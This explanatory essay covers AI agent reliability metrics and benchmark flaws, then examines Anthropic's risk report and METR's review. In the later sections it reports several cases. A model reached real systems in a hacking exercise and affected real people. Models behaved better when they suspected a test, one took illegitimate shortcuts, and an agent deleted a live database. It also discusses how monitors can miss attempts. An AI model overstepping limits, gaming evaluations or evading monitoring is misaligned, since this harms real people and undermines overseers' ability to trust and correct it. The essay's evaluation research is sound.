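The last column raises the single-try rate to the power of 16. All three models did far better than that, so their failures are concentrated on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra is almost exactly like Agent B, since its success rate for four tries in a row on one prompt was 97.5%, barely below its single-try rate.

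Each prompt requires a single answer and no tools, so this is weak evidence about agents. The ranking may also favour OpenAI. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model on a test panel had failed, and six of the seven models on the final panel came from Google or Anthropic.

For agents the evidence is more mixed. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), several agents each made three attempts at tracing the root causes of faults. When the researchers replaced a weaker model with a stronger one, the share of cases that an agent solved on some attempts but not others fell from about a third to 7% or 8%, while the share that it solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points. Here the stronger model mainly improved reliability, contrary to the Princeton finding. However, *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, a test of business tasks by the commercial firm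 Toloka, found that Claude Fable 5 succeeded in all five runs on only 57.8% of tasks, close to the 59% that Agent A would manage.

Robustness looks worse in harsher tests than Princeton's. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed, padded or falsified one source of information at a time, such as the user's request or a tool's description. Ten models lost an average of 21.8% of their normal score on one benchmark and 26.4% on another, giving robustness ratios of 0.78 and 0.74. On the first benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a higher normal score than GPT-5.6 Sol (88.0 against 85.5) but lost 46.6% of it, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7%.

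When *AgentPerturb* examined one model more closely, a false description of a tool did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. The falsely described tool still runs and returns no error, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. The time-outs and error messages in the Princeton study were easier to notice. *AgentPerturb* used only 25 tasks per benchmark, so its figures for individual models are rough.

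### Benchmarks, error bars and graders

All these scores depend on whether the benchmark's answers are right. Twenty-four of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. On the full set, an agent that confidently gave a correct answer could be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, and would then look overconfident. On GAIA, agents could be marked right without solving the task. The researchers found that agents could open a file containing the answers, could tell from file names which benchmark they were taking, and had often looked up the answers online. The team fixed all three problems before the final version.

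Such faults are common. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked enough information about the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Public benchmarks can also overstate the ability of models that have trained on similar tasks. On the company Mercor's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on GDPval, a public benchmark of office work, and 62.9% on Mercor's extended version. Fable 5 came last of the five listed models on the public version and first on the extended one. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain the change in order.

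A reworded prompt can be faulty too. In one of the Princeton examples, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. GPT-4o, which wrote the rewordings, produced one that names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the capital.

The width of the error bars on an agent's accuracy depends on whether repeated runs of the same task are independent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 105 of 130 runs, five on each of the 26 τ-bench tasks. If it behaves like Agent A, the runs are 130 independent trials, and the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 73% to 87%. If it behaves like Agent B, repeating a task adds no information, so there are effectively only 26 trials and the interval is about 62% to 92%. The error bars in the Princeton charts show one standard error, so they cover the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

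Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the success rate on any single task. Five successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data science prompt about 100 times. With 100 runs, 90 successes would put the true rate between about 83% and 94%. Comparisons based on one run can be badly wrong. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the same agent with the same model scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three attempts, a spread large enough to change which of two methods looks better.

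GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also judged the Princeton safety results. Its instructions describe exposure of personal data as a "high" severity error, but the metric counts that range as medium and gives it half weight. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a more elaborate judge for Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. This judge opens each file and inspects it as a client would, but the centre still concluded that human judges are needed. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model with an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made separately with an image generator, and a grader who looked only at the picture would have been impressed.

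In 2026 NIST published two drafts, neither yet final, that bear on these problems. In one, NIST sets out practices for benchmark evaluation and acknowledges that they also apply to properties such as robustness. In a comment on that draft, Princeton's researchers argued that benchmark evaluations today measure almost nothing but accuracy, and offered their own framework for measuring other properties. The other draft describes a four-stage method for TEVV, which Pan and colleagues summarise as setting objectives, building evaluations for the specific context, measuring, and questioning the resulting evidence. For the airline, the last stage would include asking whether last year's refund requests resemble this year's.

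### Finding out why an agent fails

A low pass^k tells the airline that something is wrong but not what to repair. Pan and colleagues adapt a standard engineering method, failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list each way a system can fail, its causes, how they would detect it, and what would limit the damage. They sort failures of AI systems into four levels, which for a refund agent could look like this:

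- Component: the agent retrieves last year's refund policy. The airline can check the date of every source.
- Operating loop: a payment times out, the agent tries again, and the customer receives two refunds. A limit on retries and a check of the account would prevent this.
- Conduct: the agent refunds $900 although it may approve only $500. The payment system should refuse the transaction, whatever the agent requests.
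- Network: one agent summarises the case for another and omits that the customer has already received a voucher. An independent check of the original record would catch it.

Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account. This is sound advice, because a spending limit in the payment system works even when the agent misunderstands its instructions. They also cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation between agents completed more tasks but broke more authorisation rules, so a higher success rate can hide worse conduct.

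Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered version of a task it had completed unaltered. They found that the model rarely questioned the altered information and often acted on it without checking. The airline could test for this by planting a false policy document and counting how often the agent detects it.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have exposed, before release, the weaknesses behind several well-known incidents. In one, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The argument is plausible for frequent failures but not for rare ones. An agent that completes 130 test runs without deleting anything could still do so in up to 2.3% of tasks, the 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three.

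### From legal words to measurements

Many of the legal terms in the earlier cases correspond to something that a tester can calculate.

| Legal wording | Closest measurement | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Accuracy" | Success rate, or recall and precision | The metric and the test cases |
| "Consistently" | Outcome consistency or pass^k, or the variation in accuracy over time | Which of these, and how much variation to allow |
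| "Robust" | Accuracy with faults or rewording, divided by normal accuracy | The kinds of fault and the lowest ratio |
| "Throughout their lifecycle" | The same tests repeated after each update | How often to test |
| "Demonstrably" | The lower end of a confidence interval | The level of confidence |
| "Appropriate", "suitably", "acceptable" | None | The threshold itself |
| "As resilient as possible" | None | What a better design could achieve |

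Whether the two agents perform "consistently" depends on how consistency is measured. Nolte and colleagues suggested that the word in Article 15 could mean low variation over time. Agent A would satisfy that reading, because its accuracy would be close to 90% every month. If the word refers to repeated attempts at the same task, Agent A does much worse than Agent B. The purpose of the Act favours checking both kinds of consistency, since two customers with identical claims can reasonably expect the same answer, and a monthly average would not reveal that they got different ones.

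"Appropriate" cannot be measured because it is a judgement about how much harm an error does and who bears it. Sometimes comparing costs can settle the question. If a wrong refund costs an airline $200, and a check by an employee costs $5 and catches every error, checking all refunds saves money once the error rate exceeds 2.5%. The airline could defend that figure to a regulator. But a similar calculation cannot determine how many suitable applicants a hiring tool may reject, because the applicants bear the loss while the employer saves the money.

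### Objections to the metrics

The overall score weights its three parts equally, though there is no strong reason to. On GAIA, doubling the weight of robustness would move the second-place agent to first. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are subjective and advise users to look at the individual metrics, but a leaderboard sorted by a single number makes that advice easy to ignore. A buyer would do better to set a minimum for each metric that matters to the job. For example, an airline might require a pass^5 of 90% for refunds and disregard whether the agent takes the same steps each time.

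The best agents still fail often, and until that changes, 90% accuracy can describe either of the airline's two agents. The metrics are therefore useful, although some critics may argue that a good enough model would be reliable anyway, since an agent that never fails is consistent. Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every day would be useless. The Princeton team answers that users can drop any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. This is reasonable for a buyer, but it would also let a vendor drop the metrics on which it does badly.

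The more serious problem is that benchmarks differ from real work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole job. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, the best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

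The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported average scores of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable could average 82% without a complete success because each piece of work can meet most of the criteria and still fall short. The test covers few tasks from one unusual employer and measures quality rather than repeatability, but its results are closer to what a buyer wants to know than a GAIA score.

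Reliability engineers could also object that none of the Princeton metrics measures reliability in their sense, which is the probability of working without failure. Rabanser and colleagues concede this, but argue that for agents in general nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet, or what its operating conditions are. They call their metrics a working tool until there is agreement. This is a fair defence of a general leaderboard, but an organisation that buys one agent for one job can settle all three questions itself. The airline can define a failure as any refund that differs from its policy, draw 300 requests at random from last month's records, and run each one through the version of the agent it intends to use. If there are no failures, the airline can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate for requests like those is below 1%.

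## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it

A company that builds a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has to consider whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. It has no past catastrophes to count, the way an airline can count an AI agent's wrong refunds, so it relies on a written argument that combines test results, monitoring records and judgement.

### The documents and the laws behind them

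A system card is a long report that a developer publishes with a new model. It gives the results of ability and safety tests, describes any bad behaviour testers saw, and lists the safeguards. (The system cards in the British defence handbook are a different kind of document.) A risk report covers all of a company's important models at one date, including those that only its staff can use, and presents an argument about how likely they are to cause catastrophic harm. It works much like the safety case for a driverless taxi.

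Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for requirements it might later set for itself. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the sabotage risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

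Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or require an outside evaluation.

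Because SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework, a cautious developer has a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for writing a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. The law's future is also uncertain, because in October Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law.

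Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026. Providers can choose to follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

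Signatories to the EU GPAI Code of Practice write a Safety and Security Framework. For each model, they also send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report with their reasons for considering its risks acceptable, and they must normally have independent evaluators test the model. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must also describe who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance.

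| Document | Covers | Main readers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model at release | The public | SB 53 requires some of the contents |
| Risk report | All important models at one date | The public, with redactions | Anthropic's own policy |
| Model Report | One model | The EU's AI Office | Code of Practice |
| Safety framework | The developer's procedures and thresholds | The public in California, the AI Office in the EU | SB 53 and the Code |

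### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the situation as of 15 July. The main models it covers are Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic considered whether a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

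Anthropic lists eight ways such harm could occur, from deliberately poor work on safety research to interference in government decisions. It then divides naturally arising misalignment into three kinds. For each kind, the risk is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by its expected harm and by the chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
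|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and present in most situations | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and present only in some situations | Low, combined with expected harm | See previous column | Low |

The evidence for the first row is that the misbehaviour Anthropic has seen looked like excessive effort to finish a task, with no signs of a hidden aim. For the second, Anthropic notes that earlier Claude models were trained similarly and showed no severe misalignment. When its researchers deliberately trained models to behave badly across many situations, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. An alignment assessment, a large set of tests for bad behaviour, found nothing comparable in the new models.

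The argument about safeguards is partly statistical. A model that meant harm would probably have to try several times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, and staff would notice at least one. If monitoring has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of five. But attempts of the same kind may all escape the same monitor, in which case monitoring is little more likely to catch one of five attempts than to catch a single attempt.

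Nearly all of this depends on the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. If that claim were false, the clean record of earlier models, the clean assessment and the lack of concerning activity in the monitoring logs would all be weaker evidence.

Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that, if models cannot hide bad behaviour, pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and safeguards would fail against it 30% of the time. The probability of both is then 0.3%. If models can hide bad behaviour, the figures might be 10% and 90%, which gives 9%. Even a 5% chance that models can hide it would raise the overall probability to about 0.7%, and most of that would come from this possibility. Anthropic gives verbal ratings, so readers cannot do this calculation with real figures.

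Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights other disclosures, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a poor substitute for an outside review because a model may share the blind spots of the models it is judging.

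A more serious gap is that Anthropic published its risk report without having examined existing transcripts from a hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI, which reported on the exercise on 4 August, had given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%).

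The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation and found that its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. None of this was a catastrophe, so the "low" rating may still be right. But this evidence was more important than almost any other for assessing the claim that known misalignment does little harm.

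### What METR concluded

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training.

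This makes their agreement less reassuring. An argument based on limited capability weakens with each stronger model, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 only 20 days later. An argument based on good safeguards could have applied to the new model too, provided somebody checked that the safeguards still worked.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the methods would probably have led to a rating of "low" even when the risk was higher, the rating is weak evidence that the risk is low, though it may still be correct.

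The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the example of five attempts, a monitor that catches 20% of attempts instead of 50% would catch at least one 67% of the time instead of 97%. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to find out.

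Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but did neither. METR clarified some wording and improved some methodology in response to Anthropic's comments, but did not change any conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the criticisms.

### When a model suspects a test

More testing could strengthen the case, but tests are less informative if a model treats them differently from real work. In tests by the UK's AISI, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

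Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 0.1% if the tests represent real use. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 96% of them, only 120 resemble work in which it suspects nothing, and the upper bound from those 120 is 2.5%. The tester may not know which 120 they are, because the model may not state its suspicion. Another 3,000 tests of the same kind would add only about 120 more trials without suspicion.

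If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion does not weaken the evidence. Anthropic asks Claude to do this, so the important measurement is how much suspicion changes its behaviour. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. To get these figures, an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity and a second model scored the findings. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% figure cannot correct the other results for it.

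A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The findings come from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. But running the same task with and without such a cue is a sound method, and a developer could apply it to a whole test suite.

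The problem also makes improvements hard to explain. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in versions of the hacking exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. The pass rate alone is consistent with both explanations, which have very different implications for deployment.

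When a model suspects that it is being tested, bad behaviour can still reveal a problem, but a clean result shows much less. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the setting is simulated. The nine runs in July support this advice, because the people in them were real.

### Embedded reviewers and the right to redact

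If tests alone cannot settle the matter, an outside reviewer needs to see training records, monitoring logs and internal discussions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Its requirements for evaluators include expertise and independence, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace.

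OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It described the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

The fullest example so far of deep access is a different METR project, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They held some 15 interviews and accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

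| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact |
| METR's research assessment, November | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Employee-like | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
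| OpenAI's four assessors | An agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it had a veto. In the other completed project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A reviewer with greater access sees more confidential information, so the strongest evidence may also be the hardest to publish. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material, which is much better than saying nothing, but readers still had to trust its judgement.

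*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. The concern about helping other laboratories go faster has some force for a safety-minded company. But a company could use it to justify withholding almost anything about how it trains models, so somebody other than the company should decide when it applies.

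### What outside review added

METR's reviews have not overturned Anthropic's main conclusions, but they have changed how readers should weigh the evidence. METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too small a sample, and the summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

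The August report has a similar problem in its section on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2", which was its early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

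"Less than two" accurately described 1.97 but gave little indication of how close Anthropic was to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider could not have reached that view from the public text alone.

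Preparing material for an outside reviewer can also uncover problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during security tests, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

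The wider search found all four incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is encouraging, but four incidents are only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. Even that assumes the four are typical and nobody adjusted the search to find them. Anthropic could learn more by planting a few dozen artificial cases and counting how many the search finds.

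Critics doubt that METR can act as a real check on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to decline an audit. METR's published criticism is evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because although Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

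Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that checking companies' claims should be the priority, because the claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, would rather have outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Anthropic's claim that monitoring would "likely" catch a harmful model is an example of this vagueness. A published detection rate for planted cases, with the number of cases and the kinds of behaviour they covered, would let outsiders test the claim.

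If a company has good reason to keep such figures secret, it could still file them with a regulator. SB 53 already requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted text of the documents they publish under the law. California could extend that duty to evidence that companies remove from outside reviews, and give a public official the power to read it and reverse redactions that protect only the company's reputation.
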